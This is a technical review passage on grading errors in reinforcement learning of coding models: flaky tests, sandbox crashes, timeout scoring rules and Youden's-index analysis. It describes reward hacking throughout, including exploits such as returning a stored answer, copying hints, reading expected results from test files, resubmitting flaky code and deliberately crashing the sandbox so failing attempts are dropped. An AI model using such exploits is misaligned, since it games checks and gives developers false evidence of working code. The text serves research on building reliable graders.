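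Ding and colleagues likewise found larger differences between environments than between repeats. They reran 1,929 archived gradings of code patches three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor. Only two gradings, both on the same task, varied between these runs, but 23 differed from the archived verdict in all six. Nine of the 23 involved tests that fetch a web page, which the isolated containers could not reach, and seven of the 23 matched the archived verdict on a second machine. Rebuilding the container images changed the majority verdict on 16 gradings. A developer should therefore repeat the screening whenever the image or the type of server changes.

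Retries can also let flaky tests through the screening. Ding and colleagues mention one training pipeline that retries failed runs of the reference solution up to ten times. Retrying is reasonable after a server crash. But if one pass in ten attempts were enough to admit a task, a test suite that rejected the reference solution half the time would pass the screening 99.9% of the time.

### Rerunning wrong solutions

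Rerunning a correct solution can reveal only false negatives, because every pass is the right verdict. Finding an intermittent false positive requires rerunning code that should fail. The unfixed code is a poor choice because it often lacks the feature altogether and fails nearly any test of it. The word-counting function with the missing lock, by contrast, does almost everything right and passes one run in five. A developer could run the reference solution and the unfixed code a thousand times each without discovering that the test sometimes passes this function.

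Ding and colleagues found a possible case of this kind. Among 112 patches that a benchmark had officially rejected, one failed eight runs and passed the ninth, all with the same configuration. They did not establish the cause, and the patch may be correct, since the official rejection came from the same tests. Another nine of the 112 passed every run. An earlier rejection is therefore not enough to label a solution as wrong, and someone has to confirm the fault without relying on the test suite.

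One way to make wrong patches for checking a test suite is to add a known fault to the reference solution, for example by removing a lock, shortening a wait or returning a stored answer. A language model can also write wrong patches that might pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used this method on SWE-bench Verified to find tests that are too weak, but running each patch many times would also expose wrong patches that sometimes pass by chance. Rejected rollouts from an early version of the model are also useful, once a reviewer has confirmed their faults, because they resemble the code the suite will have to grade.

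CodeMidas includes a version of this check. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and a reviewing agent compares the submitted code with the task statement and the test results. The pipeline rejects the task if the tests passed wrong code or failed correct code. A separate agent looks for ways to get a solution without doing the work, such as copying it from a leftover file. The wrong solutions in these checks are more realistic than the starting code, but if each attempt is graded only once, the review would miss wrong code that passes occasionally but happened to fail that time.

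The formula for missed flakes also applies here, with $p$ now the chance that the wrong code passes. Four runs would reveal the function with the missing lock 59% of the time, and ten runs 89% of the time. It helps to use many different wrong solutions, since any single one may fail every time. Spreading 100 runs over 50 solutions is more likely to reveal a lucky pass than running one of the 50, picked at random, 100 times.

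If a wrong solution passes every run, the test is too weak, which is a systematic error. If it passes only some runs, the developer can often make the test more sensitive. For the missing lock, the test could repeat the count five times and require the right total each time. If the repeats are independent, the chance of a pass falls from 20% to 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. The developer should then rerun the reference solution, because the new test can also have faults. When Rajan had a language model write additional tests, the reference solution failed 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result.

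### Flakiness in the model's own code

A test suite can be stable on the reference solution but flaky on code that a model writes. Suppose a test checks the names of the counted files against a fixed list. The reference solution sorts the names, so it always passes. A model's solution might store them in a Python set, whose order can change from run to run, and pass only when the order matches. The failures are false negatives if the task did not ask for sorted names, and the passes are false positives if it did. A model's code can also vary between runs if it waits a fixed time for background work, uses random numbers without a seed, or calls a live web service.

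Some of these problems come from tests that check more than the task requires. In CodeMidas, an agent reviews every check in a test and removes restrictions that the task statement doesn't support, including incidental ordering. This protects correct solutions that the developer did not foresee. It does not help with a race condition, where the requirement is clear but the code meets it only by luck.

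There is little evidence on how often models write code that behaves this way. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared Python test files written by coding agents with files written by people. The agents' files averaged 0.41 warning signs of flakiness, such as random numbers and direct file access, against 0.30 in the files written by people. But the study counted these patterns in the text without running the tests, and it did not examine solutions. Its results are mainly a reason to screen model-written tests with extra care.

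Flaky code earns the reward more often if the model may submit it repeatedly. Suppose the environment gives the reward as soon as any submission passes. The function with the missing lock passes one run in five, so five submissions of the same code earn the reward 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time, and ten submissions 89% of the time. The model controls how many times it submits, so training could teach it to resubmit faulty code instead of repairing it. Resubmission also helps when correct code fails by chance. If a suite wrongly rejects 18% of correct solutions, allowing a second attempt reduces this to about 3%.

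If the model can rerun the tests freely but its reward comes from one new run at the end, the faulty function passes that run only 20% of the time, however many passes the model saw earlier. Those earlier passes can still mislead the model, which may take one as proof that its code works and stop looking for the fault. In Li and colleagues' training set-up, submitting a patch ends the rollout and starts a separate hidden test suite. CodeMidas also keeps its tests outside the model's environment until the work is finished, so the model can't keep rerunning them until they pass.

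## Deciding how to score timeouts, crashes and tool errors

When a sandbox crashes or times out, the attempt may end without the verdict that even a flaky test returns. The trainer can then record a reward of zero, subtract a penalty, run the attempt again or drop it from the update. Zero is the right reward if the model caused the failure, for example by writing an infinite loop, but it may be a false negative if the environment alone caused it, which is a sandbox fault. Both kinds of failure often produce the same error message.

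### Failure rates in evaluations

The most detailed measurements come from evaluations, which test a model without training it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, under six resource settings. Under the strictest limit, the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the task's recommended resources, and the infrastructure error rate was 5.8%. The rate fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% with no limit. The model's success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

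Fewer crashes explain only part of that gap. Moving from the strictest limit to the threefold one did not detectably change the success rate, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the threefold limit cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised success by almost four, because the extra resources made new approaches possible. On one statistical task, some models start by installing large data-science packages and run out of memory before writing any code, while others write the mathematics with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. Whether those out-of-memory crashes are sandbox faults depends on whether the developer meant the memory limit to be part of the task. Either way, the model's choice of approach affects the chance of a crash.

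The effect also depends on the tasks. Anthropic found that five times the memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 percentage points on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed failures on a revised version of Terminal-Bench. They excluded roughly 27% of the original trials as infrastructure failures, such as sandbox crashes, authentication errors and model provider interruptions. They kept attempts that ran out of time and graded whatever the agent had left behind; 11.8% of these timed-out attempts passed. By contrast, *Group of Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that reuse stored skills, counts agent timeouts as failures in its evaluations. In training, counting timeouts as failures would produce false negatives unless finishing on time is part of the task.

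More than half of the failed attempts that Buchanan and colleagues analysed were timeouts. The share was 68% with one harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and 18% with another. For GPT 5.4, a much longer time limit closed most of a 20-point gap between two harnesses. A reward that depends on a time limit therefore partly measures the speed of the harness.

### Failure rates in training

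The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) gives a rare account of sandbox faults during training. Rewards had been rising slowly and some runs had collapsed. The team first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. It then audited a sample of early rollouts and found that roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

Timeouts in slow sandboxes invalidated 6% to 7% of all rollouts. Large container images had filled the disks to about 95%, so the machines were deleting old files almost continuously. Separately, sandbox startup settings could override environment variables that some test programs read, which corrupted the verdicts on 6% to 7% of samples. The team says this effectively flipped the rewards, so some of the errors may have been false positives. Fixes brought each problem below 1% and the overall sandbox error rate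 below 2%.

Training collapses became about ten times rarer after the repairs, but the team was also increasing its training data and adding new forms of supervision, so the repairs may not explain the whole drop. The model was trained with PPO, which uses a second network to estimate how well an attempt should do, so the effect might be different with GRPO.

The trainer can see a timeout, but a wrong environment variable produces a verdict that looks normal, so no rule for scoring crashes will catch it. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another silent fault in a sandbox service at Amazon. An older version of the service could report a failed command as successful if the command's status message arrived in two pieces, and the records do not show how often that happened. Running reference solutions under the training conditions can expose some silent faults. Of 500 reference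 patches, 15 got different verdicts under different conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic.

Faults can also affect some runs much more than others. In one group of 39 training runs at Amazon, 12 ran into incidents in which a shared cluster service rejected requests to create sandboxes. The other 27 obtained a sandbox on 99.7% of attempts, compared with 69.5% for the whole group. Each retry counts as a new attempt, so the failure rates overstate the share of rollouts lost. Still, two runs with the same settings can face very different fault rates if they run at different times.

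### Faults in the middle of an attempt

*Belayer* (2026), a paper on recovering from infrastructure failures, points out that a fault during a rollout can change what a training example means as well as delay it. In the worst cases the KwaiKAT Team found, the model received empty output for about 40 steps after a single fault. If the unfinished code then scores zero, the update discourages everything the model wrote, including sensible reactions to the empty output.

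Timeouts are especially ambiguous when a tool changes something. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a study of training with deliberately injected tool faults, includes a case in which a tool completes a change but reports a timeout. If this happened with the study's simulated refund tool, a model that tried again could pay the customer twice. Yan and colleagues' service never resends a command that timed out, because part of it may already have run.

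Restoring the sandbox from a saved copy avoids repeating a command, but the copy has to match the model's context. Otherwise, the context could include an edit that is missing from the restored file. *Belayer* therefore saves the files and running processes at the same point between actions and links them to the conversation up to that point.

A developer may also want to keep some tool errors in training, because the deployed model will encounter them too. The KwaiKAT Team added brief command failures and cut-off outputs to its training data so that the model would learn to keep diagnosing a problem. But if a fault hits only one rollout in a GRPO group, that rollout's behaviour looks worse by chance. One of the designs in *Luck Is Not Skill* gives every rollout in a group the same schedule of injected faults, which removes one source of luck from the comparison. Developers can do this only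 with faults they control.

### The CANOPY rule

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, set out a rule for deciding which failures count against the model. Their method, CANOPY, trains a model on AppWorld, a collection of everyday digital tasks in which the model writes and runs code against simulated applications. The rule works as follows:

1. If an attempt ends without a verdict, the server software looks for the cause.
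2. If the agent caused the failure, the reward is zero. Examples are an infinite loop, a program that uses up its own memory allowance, and requests that corrupt only that attempt's data.
3. If the server software identifies its own fault, the trainer removes the attempt from the group. Examples are an unresponsive worker process, and a worker that runs out of memory because of another attempt on the same machine.
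4. The trainer then computes the mean and standard deviation from the remaining rewards.

Suppose two attempts in a group of eight pass, five fail and one loses its sandbox to a server fault. If the lost attempt scores zero, the advantages are the same as in the first coding example: +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for every other attempt, including the lost one. If the trainer removes the lost attempt before computing advantages, the mean of the remaining seven is 2/7 (0.286) and the standard deviation is 0.452. Each success then gets 0.714 / 0.452 = +1.58, each failure gets −0.286 / 0.452 = −0.63, and the lost attempt has no effect.

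| Treatment of the lost attempt | Each success | Each ordinary failure | Lost attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score zero | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Penalise with −0.2 | +1.71 | −0.50 | −0.94 |
| Remove before computing the mean | +1.58 | −0.63 | none |
| Score zero, then ignore it in the update | +1.73 | −0.58 | none |
| Retry, and it passes | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| Retry, and it fails | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

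Pu and colleagues reject scoring the lost attempt and then ignoring it, because the false zero still affects the other attempts' advantages. The problem is clearest when the other seven attempts all pass. Scoring the lost attempt as zero gives each success an advantage of +0.38, and ignoring the lost attempt afterwards leaves no negative advantage to balance them. Removing the lost attempt before computing advantages leaves seven equal rewards, so every advantage is zero.

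Removing attempts also makes groups smaller, which slightly reduces the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, that chance is 34% with eight attempts and 30% with seven. Pu and colleagues used 32 attempts per task, and removing one from a group that large barely changes the chance.

Before Pu and colleagues stabilised the server, similar runs stopped improving when the final state passed every test on about 47% of tasks. Afterwards, comparable runs reached 73% to 74%. This difference doesn't measure the effect of the removal rule alone, because the new server software also capped each worker's memory, restarted unhealthy workers and kept attempts from corrupting one another's data. Pu and colleagues say they cannot separate the benefit of fewer false negatives from that of fewer lost attempts. They did not log how many attempts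 the rule removed, or repeat the training with all of those attempts scored as zero for comparison.

They also describe the server's diagnosis as a heuristic. The model gets an undeserved zero if a server fault is attributed to it. If the diagnosis attributes a crash that the model caused to the server, the failure disappears from the group and the remaining attempts overstate how well the model performs. They know of no way to make the diagnosis exact when the agent can run arbitrary code inside the environment.

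*ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for agents that work through commercial-style harnesses. It excludes attempts with explicit sandbox failures, such as network errors or a failed start, from both the advantage calculation and the update. Long tasks stop at a time limit. It also discards any rollout whose record splits into too many branches, because that usually means the model is repeating itself or failing to generate properly. This can remove from the training data failures similar to the endless loops that Pu and colleagues' rule would score as zero.

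*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a stricter policy. If one attempt has an unknown reward, the trainer excludes its whole group from the update and does not replace the missing attempt. Every remaining group has its full size, but the share of groups excluded rises quickly with group size. If 2% of attempts have unknown rewards at random, the trainer keeps 92% of groups of four but only 52% of groups of 32.

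### Zeros and penalties discourage long attempts

Scoring every fault as zero is simple and prevents the model from escaping a bad result by crashing the sandbox. But it also penalizes the model for server faults, which longer attempts are more likely to hit.

Suppose a sandbox has a 5% chance of failing in any ten-minute period, whatever the model does. A quick approach that takes ten minutes then finishes without a fault 95% of the time, and a slow one that takes an hour does so 0.95⁶ = 74% of the time. Suppose also that, in attempts without a fault, the quick approach solves the task 35% of the time and the slow one 40%. If faults are scored as zero, the quick approach earns the reward in 33% of all attempts and the slow one in 29%, so training favours the worse approach. If the trainer drops the faulted attempts instead, the success rates are 35% and 40%, so the slow approach scores higher.

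Penalizing faults makes the bias stronger. If each fault scores −0.2 instead of zero, the average rewards become 0.32 and 0.24, and the quick approach's lead roughly doubles. In their software-repair experiments, Pu and colleagues gave −0.2 to attempts that crashed, timed out, produced no patch or produced one that did not apply. They wanted to separate attempts that produced nothing to test from attempts that produced a wrong patch, which scored zero.

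GRPO's standardisation can greatly magnify a small difference in score between a timeout and a wrong patch. Suppose seven attempts produce wrong patches and the eighth times out. If the timeout also scores zero, the group produces no outcome-based update. With a penalty of almost any size, the timeout gets an advantage of −2.65 and each wrong patch gets +0.38. In groups without a success, training therefore teaches the model to submit a patch before time runs out, even a wrong one. This may be useful, but it also leads the model to submit more doubtful code, some of which a weak or flaky test may accept. If a server fault caused the timeout, the −2.65 discourages whatever the model happened to do in that attempt.

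### Dropping can hide failures

Dropping attempts that hit a fault works well when the faults are unrelated to whether the attempt would have succeeded. It becomes dangerous when the model can cause a failure that the server software records as a server fault.

Suppose a careful approach solves a task 40% of the time and never crashes the sandbox. A memory-heavy approach solves it only 20% of the time, but most of its failures end in crashes that the trainer drops.

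| | Careful approach | Memory-heavy approach |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 40% | 20% |
| Fails with a verdict | 60% | 20% |
| Crashes the sandbox | 0% | 60% |
| Average reward if crashes score zero | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average reward if the trainer drops crashes | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If a large group contains equal numbers of memory-heavy and careful attempts, its mean score after crashes are dropped is 0.43. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the memory-heavy approach then receives an average push of about +0.03 per attempt and the careful approach about −0.03. Scoring crashes as zero would instead give −0.10 and +0.10, so dropping them reverses the direction of training. Excluding whole groups would not solve the problem, because the memory-heavy attempts in the remaining groups would still be only those that did not crash.

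A model can learn to crash its sandbox even if it has no initial preference for doing so. Suppose an attempt is going badly after forty turns. If the model carries on and fails, in the group above it gets a negative advantage of about −0.6, which makes carrying on less likely next time. If it instead runs a command that brings down the worker, and the crash is attributed to the server software, the attempt has no effect on the update. The probabilities of the possible next actions add up to one, so making one action less likely makes the others more likely on average. The crashing command can therefore become more common without ever earning a reward. This happens only if the model crashes the sandbox mainly in attempts that are going to fail, because a crash in a good attempt would also discard a positive advantage.

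The rule of discarding rollouts with too many branches has a similar weakness. If repeated, malformed output appears mostly in failing attempts, discarding those attempts keeps that output from receiving negative advantages. Song and colleagues accept losing data to keep corrupted signals out of the update, and their training remained stable for 200 to 400 steps. This bias could still be present, because the remaining rewards can look healthy while the number of discarded attempts grows.

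No published training run appears to have tested whether a model learns to crash its sandbox in this way. The exclusion rate is the figure most likely to reveal it, but Pu and colleagues did not log it. A model could also learn to interfere with its sandbox deliberately, so a rising exclusion rate calls for a security review as well as a server check.

### Retrying can give an exploit extra chances

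If a crash has nothing to do with the code, rerunning the tests is the fairest way to handle it. Code that passes half the time will still pass half the time after the retry, and the group keeps its full size, but rerunning takes extra computing time.

The result is different when the code affects the chance of a retry. Suppose a word-counting function uses locks badly, so its threads sometimes wait for one another forever. On each run, it gives the right total 20% of the time, gives a wrong total 40% of the time and hangs 40% of the time. If hanging counts as a failure, the function passes 20% of gradings. If the grader retries every timeout until it gets a verdict, the function passes 0.2 / 0.6 = 33% of the time. Running the reference solution on the same server can help find the cause of a timeout. If the reference solution also times out, the server is probably at fault, but if it finishes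 normally, the submitted code is the more likely cause.

An exploit can gain much more from retries. Suppose it earns the reward on one grading in ten and crashes the grader on the other nine. With a single grading it succeeds 10% of the time, but with up to five gradings it succeeds 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time. With unlimited retries, it always succeeds eventually. Replacing each crashed attempt with a completely new one has a similar effect, because only the successful uses of the exploit remain in the group, so training rewards it as if it always worked.

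Yan and colleagues retry only failures that their software classifies as infrastructure problems. If the retries still produce no verdict, the trainer samples again. A failed test scores zero, and so does a patch that still cannot be applied after the grader undoes edits that came with the task's container image. This prevents retries of ordinary failures, but it relies on the same uncertain diagnosis as dropping does. The software may still retry a crash caused by the model's code if it resembles a server fault.

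Some training methods retry ordinary failures on purpose. *FC-SWE* (2026) lets a model retry a software task after failing, and puts both attempts in the same comparison group. If the rewards are 0 and then 1, the first attempt gets a negative advantage and the retry a positive one. This is safer than keeping only the final result, which would hide the failure. But the retry happens only if the first attempt fails, so the outcome of one attempt determines which others it is compared with. *FC-SWE* acknowledges that its update therefore loses the standard guarantee that subtracting a group average does not bias the direction of learning.

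## Deciding whether grading errors slow learning or change what is learned

Inconsistent LLM judges, flaky tests and sandbox faults all cause false positives and false negatives in the reward. Longer training can make up for these errors if they only make correct and wrong attempts harder to tell apart, but it can make the model worse if they let some kind of wrong attempt get as much reward as a correct one. Rad and colleagues derived a condition that separates these two cases for random errors, and later experiments show where it fails.

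### Youden's index

The condition uses Youden's index, a measure proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is the true positive rate (the share of correct attempts that the grader rewards) minus the false positive rate:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}$$

If a grader rejects 10% of correct attempts and accepts 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If it rejects 20% of correct attempts and accepts 10% of wrong ones, J is 0.8 − 0.1, which is also 0.7. A perfect grader has a J of 1.

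With pass-or-fail rewards, a correct attempt earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. GRPO subtracts the same group mean, $q$, from both and divides by the same standard deviation, $\sigma$. The gap between their expected advantages is therefore

$$\frac{\text{TPR}-q}{\sigma}-\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sigma}=\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $q$ is the share of all attempts that pass, rightly or wrongly. The derivation assumes the group is large enough to treat $q$ and $\sigma$ as fixed. The table gives the gap for three graders.

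| Grader | Model solves 5% | Model solves 50% | Model solves 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (J = 1) | 4.59 | 2.00 | 4.59 |
| FPR 10%, FNR 20% (J = 0.7) | 2.05 | 1.41 | 1.65 |
| FPR 20%, FNR 10% (J = 0.7) | 1.65 | 1.41 | 2.05 |

The two imperfect graders have the same J but different effects. False positives do more damage on hard tasks, where they make up a large share of the passes, and false negatives do more damage on tasks the model nearly always solves.

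### Three regimes and the speed of learning

Let $p$ be the share of attempts at a task that are wrong. In the simplest version of the analysis, with one correct and one wrong way of answering, it changes as follows, where $\eta$ is the learning rate:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The sign of J determines whether training favors correct or wrong attempts. If J is positive, correct attempts pass more often than wrong ones, and the share of wrong attempts shrinks towards zero. If J is negative, wrong attempts pass more often, and their share grows towards one. If J is zero, as with a grader that flips a coin or accepts everything, the reward favors neither on average.

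As long as J stays positive, its size affects only how fast the share of wrong attempts falls. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". With the grader that accepts 20% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of correct ones, the equation implies that going from 10% to 90% correct takes about 1.6 times as many steps as with a perfect grader. Rad and colleagues also give a shortcut formula in which relative speed is proportional to 1/J, which would mean that a noisier grader speeds up learning. The formula appears to be inverted, since in their own example a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

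$p$ changes slowly when it is close to 0 or 1. If the model never produces a correct attempt, $p$ stays at 1 however good the grader is, because training has nothing correct to reinforce.

### A coding experiment with injected errors

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They treated a test suite's verdict on each program as the truth and flipped it at random, with fixed probabilities for correct and wrong programs. They used groups of eight rollouts and no penalty for drifting from the reference model. They ran each setting with five seeds for 1,410 steps and measured accuracy on 594 other problems.

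| J | FPR | FNR | Solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. The experiment doesn't show that the noisy runs would eventually reach 20.8%, and Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where those runs would end up.

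When J was 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster convergence without false negatives, whereas the grader without false negatives did worse. The standard deviation of the rewards (σ) explains the result better. At a success rate of 12.8%, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives.

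The collapse at −0.1 is much larger than the equation predicts for such a weak signal. One possible cause is that the training software gave zero reward to answers over the length limit. If the model writes longer answers as it gets worse, this rule adds false negatives and lowers J further.

Other experiments with random errors have had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, versus 75.9% without flips. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, even though J was still 0.4. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular model and training set-up will learn successfully.

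Noise can also lower the model's final accuracy if training penalises it for moving away from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that the penalty then balances the pull of the reward before wrong attempts disappear. A lower J weakens that pull, so the model settles at a higher error rate however long it trains.

### Random drift around the average path

The equation describes the average path, but a real run deviates from it because small groups cause genetic drift. Rad and colleagues model this drift as a random term proportional to the learning rate. Grading errors change the size of the drift only somewhat.

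Suppose the model uses some approach in 1% of its rollouts. The approach's share of a group of G rollouts has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 / G. With eight rollouts, the standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points, several times the average share of 1%. Most groups (92%) don't contain the approach, and in most of the others, one of the eight rollouts uses it. With 32 rollouts, the standard deviation falls to 1.8 points.

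A consistent advantage soon outweighs this randomness when an approach is common, but chance may decide whether a rare approach ever appears in a group where it earns a reward. Chance may therefore also decide how long it takes for a rare exploit to first succeed. When J is zero, only random drift changes the model.

### An exploit is a wrong answer with its own false positive rate

"Rate, not fate" depends on the assumption that all wrong answers to a task share one false positive rate. Rad and colleagues sort attempts into recurring approaches, some correct and some wrong, and give every wrong approach the same expected advantage. As a result, with a good grader, the remaining wrong attempts spread evenly over the wrong approaches.

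An exploit breaks this assumption because it passes more often than other wrong answers. Its effect depends on its own pass rate, which can be compared with that of correct attempts by computing an index for each kind of wrong answer:

$$J_k=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}_k$$

Suppose 30% of the attempts at the word-counting task are correct, and the grader passes 90% of the correct ones. The other 70% of attempts fall into three kinds.

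| Kind of wrong attempt | Share of all attempts | Pass rate | $J_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 66% | 2% | 0.88 |
| Missing lock | 3% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Returns the stored total | 1% | 100% | −0.10 |

The function that returns the stored total gets a higher average reward than a correct one, because flaky tests sometimes reject correct code but never reject the stored total. Training therefore favours this exploit in the long run, though it may spread very slowly while it is rare. This happens even though the overall false positive rate is only 4.2%, which gives an overall J of 0.86 and suggests a good grader.

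The missing lock becomes rarer here because about 30% of all attempts pass. On a harder task with 5% correct attempts and the same mix of wrong ones, only about 8.5% pass, so the missing lock becomes more common at first. This continues until enough attempts are correct to raise the average pass rate above 20%.

### Systematic errors in arithmetic training

Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when a grader passes some wrong answers more often than others. They trained two models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, so that an exact program could record the true accuracy while a deliberately faulty grader supplied the rewards. Training ran for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four rollouts per problem. The table gives the share of 500 new problems solved per attempt.

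| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
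| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did modest damage in most cases, though OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the grader rejected half of its correct answers. A grader that rejected a particular format did almost no damage, because the models learned to avoid that format. A grader that accepted particular wrong answers did far more. The pattern was the same in three repeats of the main experiments with different seeds and in runs with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

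The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned the behaviour that usually accompanies each word. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, but their accuracy stalled well below the level reached in clean training. With "python", they wrote Python-like code and made up the code's output, and their arithmetic accuracy collapsed.

Egashira and colleagues measure this association with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would receive from a perfect grader. It is positive if those outputs are correct more often than the rest. They trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. When the trigger was "Reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of initial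 outputs and had a conditional advantage of −0.13, true accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.14) but appeared in only 5.9% of initial outputs. It became rarer during training, and accuracy reached 89%. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau. With "to the result", for example, accuracy ended at 68%.

A trigger also has to be something the model can learn to produce. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty rule had no effect on it. When the grader accepted wrong answers of a certain length, the models mostly failed to hit that length reliably, and the error only delayed learning.

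A grader with a lower overall error rate can even lead to worse training results. Egashira and colleagues took the rule that accepted answers close to the truth and restricted it to accept errors on only one side, such as overestimates. The restricted rule accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training ended with worse results, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided rule steadily pushed the model towards overestimating or underestimating.

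In the experiment most like a flaky test, the triggers worked only some of the time. When "python" earned a false positive 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's training at first moved toward collapse, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models did not learn to use the trigger, and training was nearly as fast as with a clean grader.

These results fit the comparison of pass rates. The grader always accepted correct answers, so a wrong output containing "python" had a $J_k$ of about 0.2 when the trigger worked 80% of the time and 0.5 when it worked half the time. With a $J_k$ of 0.2, the trigger can spread while most attempts fail, but correct answers receive more reward on average once the model finds them. When the trigger always works, $J_k$ is zero and the exploit receives the same reward as a correct answer. What the model learns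 then depends on which of the two it produces more readily, which may be why the starting frequency mattered so much.

### An exploit that displaced correct answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a task in which a correct answer and an exploit earn the same reward. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules, but the grader checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the correct last pair, so copying the hint always produced a wrong answer that passed.

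Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, was first trained on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. It then went through 20 rounds of GRPO, with 320 rollouts in total. On test prompts, the share of answers the grader accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds showed the same pattern. A second starting mixture gave nearly the same result, with correctness falling from 31.2% to 0.5%.

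A developer would not have seen the problem from the overall J at the start of training. The grader then accepted every correct answer and about 56% of the wrong ones (39.1 of the 69.5 percentage points), so J was about 0.44. The theory for random errors predicts that a model will learn at that value. But the 56% was an average over wrong answers that always passed, such as copied hints, and wrong answers that never did. Training removed the ones that failed and kept the ones that passed, so by the end the grader accepted over 99% of wrong answers and J was close to zero.

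Moya and colleagues also derive when accepted errors grow as a share of all accepted answers. Let $q_H$ be that share. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the parameter changes that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. The share grows if

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q_H\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

The second term is never negative, and for given parameter changes it increases with the share, so accepted errors can reinforce themselves. The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. If the first term is negative enough to outweigh the second, the share shrinks. The result assumes exact gradients and a grader that never rejects correct answers.

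In their simulations with a small neural network, the result depended on what share of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When the share was 10%, correctness rose throughout the recorded period. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. The language model started at 56% because the researchers had trained it to copy hints, so its collapse shows how far an established exploit can spread, but not how often a model would discover one.

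A developer can't detect this failure from the training record alone. Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, answers, rewards and gradients would look exactly the same if every accepted answer were correct, so someone has to check accepted answers by other means. In the language-model experiment, correcting the update using true labels for a quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run, raised correctness to 95.2%.

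### Exploits that work on many tasks

The false positive rate also doesn't measure how many tasks the same exploit works on. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems. The grader accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem, so the number of accepted errors was the same in every condition. In one condition the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in another it was the same for all 64.

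Before training, about 13% of the answers that passed were wrong, averaged over problems. After training, that share was 2.5% when the grader accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, and 16% when it accepted the same one for all of them. True accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second. The 16% is an average over ten runs that varied widely, with a median of 11% and one run at 56%. But with three times the learning rate, the shared wrong answer became more common in all ten runs.

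Li and colleagues attribute the difference to parameters shared across problems. If a wrong answer is rewarded on one problem but marked wrong on the other 63, the updates from those 63 make it less likely on every problem. If it is rewarded on all 64, the updates reinforce each other and the answer becomes more likely. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters. The same reasoning suggests that returning 4812 is less dangerous than reading the expected result from a test file, because reading the file works on every task with readable tests.

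### Estimating a rate for each kind of wrong answer

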